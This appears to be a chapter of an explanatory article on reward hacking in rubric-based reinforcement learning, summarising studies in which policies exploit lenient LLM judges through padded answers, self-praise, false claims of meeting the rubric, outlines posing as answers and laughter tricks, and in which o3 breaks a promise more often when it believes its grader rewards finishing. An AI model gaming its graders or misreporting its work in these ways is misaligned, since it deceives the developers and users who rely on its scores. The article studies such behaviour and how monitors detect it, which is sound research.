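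Finer scores also change how much each criterion counts. Fan and colleagues measured how much each criterion's score rises, on average, when an answer satisfies it. For Mistral-7B, these rises averaged 22 across criteria, with a standard deviation of about 9. Even if a developer weights two criteria equally, one whose rise is a standard deviation above the average therefore moves the total about two and a half times as much as one whose rise is a standard deviation below it. Rescaling the scores to equalize these rises lowered the share of correctly ordered groups from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because it magnified the noise in criteria with small rises. Limiting extreme differences worked better, and a policy trained that way scored highest on WritingBench among the methods they compared.

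Fan and colleagues attribute the imbalance partly to judges scoring clear criteria more decisively than vague ones. In a rubric for Anna's letter, "names Martin" could therefore affect the score more than "sounds sincere", even if both had the same weight.

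## How do models learn to exploit the judge's mistakes?

A judge's errors do the most damage when they consistently favour the same kind of answer. If a judge regularly mistakes vague offers of help for specific ones, training makes vague offers a little more likely each time, until the model writes them routinely.

GRPO also makes such habits hard to unlearn. Once every answer in a group contains the vague offer, the undeserved credit raises all their rewards equally and so doesn't affect the advantages. An answer that left out the offer would then score below the group's average, and training would make that answer less likely.

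### Checking the credit a verifier gives

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tracked this process by having a second set of judges check the credit that the training judge gave. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 scientific ones. Each prompt came with weighted criteria from RubricHub, a collection of machine-written rubrics. The two runs in each subject differed only in the verifier, the judge that decides whether an answer meets each criterion. One used GPT-4o-mini, and the other used GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate and costs much more to run.

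A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) applied the same rubrics to the same answers but had no influence on training. Before training, the researchers compared candidate verifiers with the panel's majority vote on answers from the untrained model. The table shows the percentage of all criteria on which each verifier agreed with the panel, and the percentage that the verifier credited but the panel rejected.

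| Verifier | Agreement, medicine | Wrongly credited, medicine | Agreement, science | Wrongly credited, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1 | 4.8 | 92.1 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9 | 10.3 | 75.8 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9 | 37.1 | 67.5 | 31.0 |

The weaker verifiers mostly erred by giving undeserved credit. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which the researchers did not use for training, wrongly refused credit on only 1.0% of the medical criteria. Undeserved credit is more dangerous than wrongly refused credit because a policy can exploit it to raise its score.

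### How much of the new credit is undeserved?

A rising reward can come from better answers, undeserved credit or both. To separate them, Mahmoud and colleagues tested the policy on 300 prompts every 25 training steps and picked out the newly credited criteria, those that the verifier accepted in this test but not in the previous one. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit, by weight, that all three panel judges reject:

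$$E(t) = \frac{W_{\text{rejected}}(t)}{W_{\text{new}}(t)}$$

Here $W_{\text{new}}(t)$ is the total weight, across all prompts, of the criteria that the verifier newly credits at test $t$, and $W_{\text{rejected}}(t)$ is the part of that weight from criteria that the whole panel rejects. If the verifier newly credits five equally weighted criteria and the panel unanimously rejects two, the rate is 40%. If one panel judge accepts one of those two, the rate falls to 20%, so the measure tends to underestimate the problem.

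| Subject | Verifier | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the panel judged about two thirds of the new credit (not of all credit) to be undeserved. The panel's own reward for the policy's answers rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then drifted down to 0.36 by step 450, while the verifier's reward kept climbing. The run therefore fits the broad definition of reward hacking but not the strict one, which requires the policy to end up worse than it was before training.

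The trend in the share of new credits that are undeserved matters more than its level. The policy writes a new answer for each test, so some criteria gain credit by chance, and a lenient verifier will wrongly accept some of them even if the policy has learned nothing. The share can also rise because genuine improvement slows. If undeserved credits stay at 39 per 25 steps while deserved ones fall from 61 to 21, the share rises from 39% to 65%. Mahmoud and colleagues report that the errors became more numerous as training continued, so slowing improvement can't be the whole explanation.

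Larger policies were no less prone to exploiting the verifier. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier in medicine, the 14- and 32-billion-parameter policies received more reward from the panel than the 7-billion-parameter one, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

### Three kinds of mistake

The four runs produced 53,447 cases in which the verifier gave new credit that the whole panel rejected. For each case, GPT-5.4 read the judges' explanations and wrote a sentence explaining the verifier's mistake without mentioning the topic. A smaller model then sorted these sentences into categories. The examples in the table are invented and use Anna's condolence letters.

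| Mistake | Share of cases | Invented criterion | What the verifier wrongly accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting a compound criterion that the answer only partly meets | 36.0% | "Names Martin and recalls something he did" | Letter A, which recalls the passport and the teacups but never uses his name |
| Treating implied content as stated | 34.6% | "Tells Ruth that she need not reply" | Letter A, because it asks her no questions |
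| Matching the topic loosely | 29.4% | "Offers a specific kind of help" | Letter D, because it says "If there is anything I can do" |

The most common subtype, at 32.9% of all cases, was accepting an answer that met only one of two required conditions. The verifier made this error despite explicit instructions to refuse credit unless an answer met every part of a criterion. Splitting compound criteria into separate ones might help more, but Mahmoud and colleagues did not test this.

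GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but both made the three kinds in nearly the same proportions. These proportions barely changed during training. This suggests that the policy was producing more answers that looked roughly right, for which criteria are hardest to check, rather than discovering more elaborate tricks.

The examples also show why strictness may be less useful in matters of taste. In medicine, a patient may miss a warning that the answer only implies, so a verifier should give credit only if the warning is stated. But a good letter or story often leaves things unsaid. A verifier that gives no credit for anything implied would mark down letter A and push the policy towards letter C, which tells Ruth that grief is normal and that no reply is necessary.

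### A warning from the policy's own probabilities

Calculating the exploitation rate takes three frontier judges, which many developers can't afford to run throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore devised the self-internalization gap, a diagnostic that needs no judge. It measures how closely the policy's ordinary answers resemble those it writes when it can read the rubric.

They put the rubric in the policy's instructions and had it write ten answers to each of 300 prompts. They then calculated how probable each of these answers was for the same policy, first with the rubric in its instructions and then with only the original prompt. The gap is the average difference in log-probability per token:

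$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left[\ell_j^{\text{prompt}} - \ell_j^{\text{rubric}}\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers, and $\ell_j^{\text{prompt}}$ and $\ell_j^{\text{rubric}}$ are the average log-probabilities of the tokens in answer $j$ without and with the rubric. Suppose a typical token has a probability of 0.20 without the rubric and 0.30 with it. The gap is $\ln(0.20/0.30)$, or −0.41. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 0.27, the gap shrinks to −0.11. A gap near zero means that the policy writes almost as it would if it were given the rubric.

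This comparison is useful because the model could already follow the rubrics. In medicine, the panel gave the untrained policy 0.75 when its instructions included the rubric, roughly twice the highest score it reached without the rubric in the run that used GPT-4o-mini. Its answers with the rubric stayed good throughout training, which made them a fairly stable target.

In each of the four runs, the correlation between the gap and the panel's reward was between 0.91 and 0.97. Under the weak verifier, the gap stopped closing partway through training, and it reached its best point within 100 steps of when the panel's reward did. The verifier's reward peaked at or near the end of every run, so it did not show that the policy had stopped improving.

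Stopping at the right moment made little difference in these runs, though. In the medical runs with the weak verifier, across three policy sizes, the checkpoint with the highest verifier reward had a panel reward 0.45% to 1.81% below the best. Using the gap to choose the checkpoint reduced that shortfall to at most 0.13%. Early stopping avoids the late decline, but it can't recover the improvement that a better verifier would have produced. The gap also can't reveal faults in the rubric, because it is measured against answers written to follow the rubric. If a model that follows Anna's checklist writes letter C, the gap will close as the policy's ordinary letters become stiffer.

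### Planting a flaw to see when the policy finds it

An ordinary judge has many flaws at once, and nobody knows exactly when a policy begins to exploit one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment called CHERRL in which the flaw is known because they put it there. One judge scores an answer against the rubric. A second judge looks only for a chosen feature, and the policy's reward is

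$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{rubric}}(x,y) + \alpha\, b(y)$$

Here $r_{\text{rubric}}$ is the first judge's score, $b(y)$ is 1 if the answer $y$ contains the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. With the main setting of $\alpha = 0.5$, a letter that the first judge scores 0.6 gets a reward of 1.1 if it contains self-praise, which is more than the 0.9 for a better letter without it.

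The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B either to follow written instructions from the VerInstruct dataset or to answer health questions from HealthBench. Both judges were Qwen3.5-27B. The four planted features were particular words, phrases of blessing or reassurance, self-praise and a rigid three-part format. Each run used one task and one feature, which gave eight combinations.

The policy exploited the flaw in six of the eight cases. It never learned to use blessing phrases on VerInstruct or the three-part format on HealthBench, perhaps because it rarely produced them there at the start. For the other six, the researchers counted hacking as starting at the first step where the average bonus and the share of high-scoring answers containing the feature both passed set thresholds. They tried twelve pairs of thresholds and used the most common starting step.

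| Task | Planted feature | Odds ratio before hacking | Hacking began at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part format | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The odds ratio divides the odds of finding the feature in a successful answer during the first 60 steps by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one. If 10% of unsuccessful answers contain self-praise, a ratio of 0.53 means about 5.6% of successful ones do.

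Within each task, the policy found features with higher ratios sooner. This is probably because rewarding good answers also reinforces whatever usually comes with them, so a feature common in good answers spreads before the bonus has much effect. Changing the size of the bonus changed when the policy found each feature, but not the order. Six runs can't establish the cause, however. The ratio also doesn't measure how common a feature is, so self-praise may have taken hold late partly because it was rare. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) addresses the related problem of predicting, before training, which of a judge's flaws a policy will exploit.

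After its discovery, a habit spread faster if the model could produce it easily. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the three-part format in 66% of attempts and each of the other habits in at least 95%. In the format run, going from 20% to 30% of high-scoring answers took about 140 steps regardless of the size of the bonus, while the other habits spread much faster.

Rewarding self-praise did the most damage. The HealthBench score was 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted flaw and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, the corresponding scores were 31.7, 33.3 and 23.7. Both self-praising models scored lower than the untrained one, so they meet even the strict definition of reward hacking. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which a language model compares answers, the self-praising model trained on VerInstruct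 scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the one trained without a flaw. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge also rewarded some of the habits the policies had learned.

### Can a monitor spot the moment?

CHERRL can also test methods of detecting hacking, because the training step at which the hacking starts is known. Wang, Hao and colleagues built a language-model agent that reads the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores in the training log, but can't see the separate bonus. The agent compares early answers with late ones, proposes a pattern that might be earning undeserved reward, writes code to count it and then searches for the step at which it began to increase sharply.

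With the better of two underlying models, its estimates for the six runs were off by a total of 120 steps. The three-part format accounted for 82 of those steps. That habit spread so gradually that its start could fall anywhere from step 301 to step 443, depending on the threshold used. General-purpose coding agents given the same logs were off by 198 to 420 steps. A simpler monitor, which read the policy's reasoning and answers at 16 fixed points, missed the hacking in three of the six runs.

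The simple monitor probably failed because it assessed each point separately. A polite closing sentence becomes suspicious only when it has spread to most answers. All six runs contained a flaw that the policy had exploited, so these results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. False alarms could be a serious problem in creative writing, where a policy may also change its style because it has improved.

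### Answers that only claim to be right

In CHERRL, the researchers deliberately rewarded self-praise. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) saw it arise with an ordinary rubric judge in *OPD Before RL*, which compared two ways of preparing a model for reinforcement learning on scientific questions. In the first, the model imitated complete answers from a larger teacher model that was given the rubric. In the second, called on-policy distillation, the model wrote its own answers without the rubric, and training moved its probabilities at every token towards those of a teacher that was given the rubric.

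Both versions were then trained against rubric scores from Qwen3-32B. After 600 steps, the model that started with imitation scored 0.830 and the one that started with distillation scored 0.894. But a search for typical phrases flagged 75.2% of the first model's answers, and 1.7% of the second's, for mentioning the rubric or vouching for their own correctness, structure or length.

One task was a derivation in statistical physics. The first model's answer described a derivation without giving one, and included claims that it was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric. The judge gave this answer full marks and gave 0.648 to the second model's answer, which contained actual formulas.

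The researchers then had the same judge regrade the flagged answers. They told it to ignore bare claims of correctness and to quote the text that satisfied each criterion. A further check removed credit when the quotation was missing or was only a heading.

| Preparation before reinforcement learning | Original score | Score after regrading |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the teacher's answers | 0.830 | 0.404 |
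| On-policy distillation | 0.894 | 0.889 |

For the first model, the new instructions alone lowered the score to 0.422, and checking the quotations lowered it by only another 0.018. So the judge could recognise most of the empty answers once it was clearly told to look for them. But Wang, Shi and colleagues used the stricter grading to evaluate answers, not as the training reward, so their results don't show whether a policy would learn to defeat it too.

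They suggest that the student picked up the habit while imitating the teacher. The teacher had instructions to maximise its rubric score without mentioning the rubric, and some of its answers may have included claims of success alongside real content. The student could have learned both, and reinforcement learning could then have strengthened the claims whenever the judge accepted them as proof that the answer met a criterion. If so, the student began reinforcement learning with a habit that the CHERRL policies took more than 450 steps to develop.

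Removing the instruction to maximise the score didn't solve the problem. In another run, the model whose training had started with imitation began to write outlines instead of answers. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmentation, it wrote instructions to provide a quantitative example and discuss the performance implications, and the judge gave it 30 out of 30. After 896 training steps, regrading lowered this model's average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

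Undeserved full marks also produced many ties. After 600 steps in the original run, the judge gave full rubric credit to all eight answers in a group for 41.2% of the prompts.

### When laughter counts as a joke

Humour is more a matter of taste. *Comedic Fool's Gold* (Larson, 2026) trained a model to be good company in conversations about everyday office tasks. Part of the reward came from an audience model, a language model that continues the conversation as the other participant. This part increased with the probability that the continuation began with laughter.

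This judge predicts what comes next instead of checking criteria as a rubric verifier does. That creates a weakness, because laughter in a conversation often follows other laughter. When Larson added "Haha!" to the policy's replies in 500 conversations, the log-probability of laughter rose by 6.36 nats on average, which corresponds to multiplying the probability by nearly 600. Adding "Okay." made almost no difference, and "Nice!" raised the log-probability by 1.19 nats.

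Larson designed these tests to find weaknesses in the reward. They don't show that the trained policy learned the trick, and its rate of laughter rose only from 5.4% to 6.0% in the final run's main evaluation.

The first fix deleted the policy's laughter from the copy of the conversation that the audience model reads, but the partner's laughter still raised the policy's score. A partner's laugh added about 0.10 to the humour score on the turns that followed it, while the final training run improved that score by only 0.009. The revised scorer therefore deletes both speakers' laughter. This almost eliminated the advantage of adding "Haha!", "lol" and the like, but "xD" and three emoji that weren't on the deletion list still added 4.4 to 5.6 nats.

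Larson had also tried rewarding replies that were surprising but still made sense in context. The test accepted 13 of 50 replies whose words had been shuffled, compared with 12 of 50 witty ones. A fluency filter removed the nonsense but also rejected some of the witty replies that the reward was supposed to encourage, and Larson abandoned the combined reward after it failed further checks. Removing laughter could also make replies less funny, since a laugh can be part of the humour. No panel of readers rated the trained model, so the study doesn't show whether it became funnier.

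### Does training teach a model to side with its grader?

In all these cases, the policy could have learned a habit that raised its reward without knowing that a judge existed. A capable model might also learn a more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, call this reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* introduces a test for it, and *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) gives the full results.

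The test changes what a model believes about its grader and checks whether its behaviour changes to match. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented articles, memos and similar documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The grader and the leadership have to disagree because a model that learns only the grader's preference may assume that everyone else shares it, and follow it to be helpful.

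Both copies were then given a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that they needed to finish. The researchers ran this experiment on an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
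|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader rewarded. Its 87% rate was close to the rate before it had learned from any of the documents, so most of the difference came from the model becoming honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. On coding style, where neither choice is better, the tendency to side with the grader also grew during training, though the increase was weaker or uncertain on some tasks.

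Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, another safety group, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the version that hadn't learned to cheat. In Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15 points. Learning to exploit a grader can therefore make a model more likely to follow the grader's preferences in other ways, but the size of this effect varies greatly between models.

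This setting differs a lot from rubric rewards for writing. The evidence about change over time comes from a single training run, and the tests were mostly short programming tasks. The documents described graders that score code automatically, not an LLM judge that checks a story or a letter against criteria. The answers in *OPD Before RL* that announced they met the rubric look as if the model wrote them for a grader, but it could have learned those phrases by imitation. Changing the model's beliefs about the grader and checking whether the phrases disappear would help distinguish the two explanations.

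If a policy has learned one bad habit, training it with a judge that penalises the habit can remove it. But a reward-seeking policy might behave well only where it predicts the new judge will check, and continue as before elsewhere.

### What a stronger judge repairs

Replacing GPT-4o-mini with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier reduced exploitation and also improved the policy. Mahmoud and colleagues tested the medical policies on HealthBench, whose criteria come from physicians. The untrained model scored 0.214. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the score peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and fell to 0.277 by step 450. This is a loss of about a fifth of the gain, although they report a quarter. With GPT-OSS-120B, the score reached 0.319 after 350 steps and was still 0.316 at step 450.

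The two verifiers look much more alike in an ordinary accuracy test. The researchers compared the verifiers' decisions with pass-or-fail decisions by medical and scientific experts, using a score that weights passes and failures equally. GPT-OSS-120B scored about 80 out of 100 in both subjects, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The difference was modest on answers written by other models, but it became large when a policy trained against each verifier's errors for hundreds of steps.

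In the same comparison, the three panel judges scored between 79 and 81 against the experts, about the same as GPT-OSS-120B. The panel unanimously rejects 15% to 28% of the strong verifier's new credit, but some of those rejections may be the panel's own mistakes. Improving the verifier further would require a more reliable standard to measure it against, and expert decisions are harder to get for a criterion like "sounds sincere" than for a medical fact.

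Developers can also make a judge harder to exploit without replacing it. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random part of each rubric from the reward at every training step and scores all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria. In medicine and science, this made models less prone to raising their scores from the training judge without also improving according to a stronger judge. Removing 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best. If the criteria have equal weights, an answer's average reward over many random selections equals its reward on the full rubric, so the same answers still score best on average. The method may help because any single exploit raises the reward less reliably.

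All these repairs bring the reward closer to the rubric's criteria, but they can't add a criterion that the rubric lacks. Even when a model was trained with the strong verifier, judges working without a rubric usually preferred the untrained model's answers.

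## What happens when the judge is right but the rubric is incomplete?

A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still give a bad answer full marks if no criterion covers what is wrong with it. The policy learns to supply whatever the rubric lists, and the rest of the answer can get worse without lowering the score.

### Why good features are easier to list than faults

Most criteria are presence criteria, which require an answer to contain something, such as a fact, a warning or a memory of someone who has died. Absence criteria penalise something the answer should not contain, such as a false statement. A physician can list six things that a reply about a rash should mention, but nobody can list every way the reply might mislead, ramble or frighten the patient.

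A rubric with only presence criteria also fails to discourage padding, because adding text almost never lowers the score. An extra sentence may satisfy a criterion that the answer had missed, but it rarely undoes one that the answer already met.

For factual tasks, one broad absence criterion covers many possible errors. "Contains no false medical statement" is hard to apply, but a judge can check each statement against a reference. The equivalent for a condolence letter, "contains nothing tactless", leaves the judge to decide what is tactless. Narrower bans tend to forbid things that are sometimes right. A rule against trivial details would penalise the teacups in letter A, and a rule against humour would be wrong for a letter about a man who was funny.

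Faults of style also tend to lie in the text as a whole. Letter C describes Martin's errand as "helpful of him", which is true and polite, and no sensible rubric would ban that sentence. The letter is cold because every sentence is like that. A joke can have a good set-up and a surprising punchline, then fail because the next line explains it.

### The same judges, with and without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues tested for this problem with the medical model they had trained under their strong verifier. The same three frontier judges compared the final model's answers to 500 prompts with the untrained model's answers. In one comparison, the judges used the rubric. In the other, they saw only the question and the two answers, and rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall.

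The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. On 304 of the 432 prompts without ties, the majority chose the trained model's answer with the rubric and the untrained model's answer without it.

| Rating without the rubric (1–7) | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
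| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

A stronger verifier still reduced the damage. In the four training runs, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science with the weak verifier, compared with 0.95 and 0.31 with the strong one.

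### Where the weight in the rubrics lay

To look for a cause, Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort the 12,956 criteria for these prompts by what each one checks.

| Type of criterion | Share of weight (%) | Satisfied before training (%) | Satisfied after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a specific claim | 49.4 | 21.1 | 33.7 |
| Lists certain items | 17.9 | 28.0 | 46.1 |
| Has a certain style | 11.3 | 54.2 | 59.9 |
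| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4 | 25.6 | 60.4 |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3 | 35.0 | 58.4 |
| **All presence criteria** | **90.2** | **27.6** | **42.5** |
| Contains no errors | 3.6 | 36.2 | 39.1 |
| Avoids something specific | 5.0 | 59.4 | 53.0 |
| **All absence criteria** | **8.6** | **51.6** | **49.6** |

With these weights, a gain of one percentage point on the presence criteria offsets a loss of more than ten points on the absence criteria. Safety disclaimers, which a model can add to almost any medical answer, rose the most, but the judges' rating for safety fell slightly.

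The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training. Across eight stages of training, answers to the same prompt that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20). Meeting absence criteria had no such link with length.

Mahmoud and colleagues call this evidence correlational. Comparing each prompt with itself controls for differences in difficulty between prompts, but length, presence scores and false claims could all have risen during training for separate reasons. The researchers repeated the comparison on HealthBench prompts, where the overall rating fell by only 0.24. They describe the smaller effects there as consistent with HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, which give presence criteria 76.1% of the weight. But the balance of those rubrics can't explain the smaller fall in ratings, because the model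 never trained on them and the judges didn't use them. A proper test would be to shift weight from presence to absence criteria and train again, which they name as a next step.

### Do judges without a rubric know better?

The judges without a rubric still had standards, and some of these came from their instructions. They had to rate five qualities, including conciseness and relevance, and to score an answer listing many items with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. These instructions were closer to a short general rubric than to no rubric, and they favoured brevity.

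The scale for factual correctness had a similar effect because it counted errors. One or two minor errors earned a 5, and five or more earned a 1. If one claim in ten is false, an answer with 10 claims contains one error and an answer with 50 contains five, so the longer answer gets a 1 even though its claims are just as reliable. Something like this may have happened, since answers that met more presence criteria had more false claims but not a higher proportion of them. Counting errors is still reasonable in medicine, where each false statement could harm a patient.

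Judges without a rubric also sometimes choose answers that people don't prefer. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o without a rubric picked the answer people had preferred in only 67.1% of pairs. Mahmoud and colleagues used newer judges, but they checked those judges against experts only on individual criteria, and no person compared the two models' answers.

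The result is hard to dismiss as one judge's quirk, because the three judges came from three companies and each preferred the untrained model on 68% to 73% of prompts. An answer that is nearly three times as long and contains more false claims is probably worse for most patients. The same method would prove less about matters of taste. A judge that favors brevity would rightly prefer letter A to letter B, but it might also score letter D highly, which is short because it says nothing specific.

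### Rewarding an answer that nobody can honestly give

A rubric can also omit the possibility that the request has no good answer. For *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) collected 169 tasks that press for a conclusion the supplied documents can't support. For each task they wrote a certificate, which lists the claims that the documents permit and those they prohibit. Eleven language models then wrote rubrics from the question and documents alone, with no hint in the prompt that anything was unusual.

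Claude Opus 5 read each rubric and wrote an attacking answer meant to score as high as possible. A smaller model scored this answer and a prepared honest one against the rubric, and Opus 5 checked the attacking answer against the certificate. A rubric counted as exploited if the attacking answer violated the certificate but still scored at least as high as the honest one.

One task asked for a single probability, without hedging, that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, but the documents reported no trials of prevention. A Claude Sonnet model wrote the rubric, which gave 30 of its 100 points for stating a number without hedging. It gave another 20 for putting the chance of preventing infection at 0.0%, which treats a lack of evidence as evidence of no effect. The attacking answer said 0.0% and scored 100, while the honest answer, which explained that the documents support no estimate,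 scored 36.

Across 150 tasks, the attacker exploited between 8% and 26% of the rubrics, depending on which model wrote them. On 45 hard tasks the range was 36% to 98%, but the researchers had picked those tasks because attacks had already succeeded on them against at least two of three reference models. When the researchers wrote rubrics for the same 45 tasks from the certificates, none of the attacks succeeded, so better rubrics than the generated ones were possible.

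Telling the models to reward faithful use of the evidence helped only partly. On the hard tasks, it lowered the rate from 36% to 22% for Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for a GPT-5.6 model and from 67% to 49% for Sonnet 5. Chance could explain the first two drops.

The exact rates are uncertain. Qin and colleagues kept the rubrics, attacks and scores fixed and changed only the model that checked answers against the certificates. The exploitation rate was 33.3%, 66.7% or 75.6%, depending on the checker. The attacker also read each rubric before writing, whereas a policy in training has to find the rubric's gaps by trial and error, without seeing it.

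Requests for personal writing can also be impossible to meet truthfully. If Anna had never met Martin, a rubric with the criterion "recalls a specific memory of him" would reward a letter containing an invented memory.

### Splitting criteria that most answers meet

Shen and colleagues try to make rubrics more complete by breaking up broad criteria. A language model first reads the prompt and eight sample answers and proposes a rubric. If more than two answers satisfy a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones. "Offers help", which all four of Anna's letters satisfy, might become "names a task" and "says when".

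One filter then drops any criterion that favours answers from a weak model, Llama3-8B, over those from GPT-4o, and a second drops criteria that repeat existing ones. The process stops after 15 rejected proposals. On one benchmark, it increased the average number of criteria per rubric from 7.4 to about 20.

More criteria help only if they measure different things. Shen and colleagues derive a bound on how often a rubric picks the worse of two answers, and the bound falls as a certain ratio rises. Take $k$ equally weighted criteria, each of which leans towards the better answer by an average of $\mu$, with noise of variance $\sigma^2$. If the noise in any two criteria has correlation $\rho$, the ratio is

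$$\frac{k\,\mu^2}{\sigma^2\,\bigl(1+(k-1)\rho\bigr)}$$

Twenty criteria give a ratio 20 times that of a single criterion if their noise is uncorrelated, but only 1.9 times if the correlation is 0.5. The method therefore lowers the weights of criteria whose verdicts overlap.

The table shows how often GPT-4o picked the better answer under each kind of rubric. JudgeBench covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and the other test uses people's votes on a public website.

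| Rubric given to the judge | JudgeBench (%) | Human votes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9 | 55.2 |
| Written after reading sample answers | 66.8 | 64.7 |
| Split and filtered, equal weights | 70.0 | 71.2 |
| Split and filtered, weights adjusted for overlap | 73.3 | 73.7 |

A judge did worse with a rubric written from the prompt alone than with no rubric, so poor criteria can make a judge miss differences it would otherwise detect.

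Shen and colleagues also used these rubrics to train two small models on 4,000 everyday prompts. The reward rose by up to 160%, compared with 10% to 20% for earlier kinds of rubric. But each model was scored with the rubrics it was trained on, and stricter rubrics leave more room for improvement. Scores on outside tests are better evidence. On the hard part of HealthBench, Qwen3-4B gained 16.0 points in instruction following, 12.5 in completeness and 5.5 in accuracy.

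The two largest gains are in qualities that presence criteria already reward. Splitting produces more detailed requirements, but it isn't designed to find new faults. The first filter is also risky for matters of taste, because it assumes that the stronger model writes better. If a weaker model wrote plainer letters, the filter would discard a criterion that rewards plainness.

### Making additions cost something

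*Eat Your Precision* (2026) proposes a more direct remedy for padding. It divides an answer into small units and measures precision, the share of units that are both necessary and correct. The usual rubric score serves as recall, the weighted share of the wanted content that the answer covers. The reward is a weighted harmonic mean of the two, which with equal weights is

$$r = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

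An answer that meets every criterion scores 0.67 if only half of its sentences are necessary, while one that meets 80% of the criteria with no unnecessary sentences scores 0.89. The judge no longer needs a list of faults, since anything unnecessary lowers the score. But what counts as necessary in a letter is a matter of taste. Ruth doesn't need to hear about the teacups, so a strict judge could mark the best detail in letter A as unnecessary.

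A weighted sum also lets a policy make up for missing an important criterion by meeting several easy ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) therefore groups related criteria and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets all of them. Each group also includes a clause describing a failure. All-or-nothing credit suits medical protocols, where skipping one step can make the others useless. But a good letter can omit almost any single element, so this grouping would probably push a model towards letter C.

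### Attacking the rubric before training

A developer can also look for a rubric's gaps before the policy exploits them. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write an answer that satisfies every criterion but contains a serious defect. A verifier confirms that the answer gets full marks, and a separate quality judge confirms that the defect is real and makes the answer substantially worse. Another model then revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria are still intact.

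For example, if the question is "What is the capital of France?" and the original rubric checks only for "Paris", an answer that places Paris in Asia gets full marks until the repair adds a check on that claim. The repair cycle runs for at most seven rounds. On JudgeBench, the average rubric grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria, so the gains came from better criteria rather than longer lists.

Across nine sets of answer pairs, the repaired rubrics chose the preferred answer 77.09% of the time, compared with 70.11% for the original rubrics and 73.97% for the best competing method. Accuracy fell to 71.69% when the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing out a complete bad answer, and to 72.80% when it wrote answers without trying to make them bad.

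In the same tests, the equal-weight version of Shen and colleagues' method averaged 72.11%. On ordinary chat it scored 59.95%, below the 64.38% of the unrepaired rubrics. The attack-and-repair method seems to help most where a defect is easiest to confirm. It raised scores by almost 13 points on JudgeBench's mathematics problems and by about 4 points on chat, to 68.48%.

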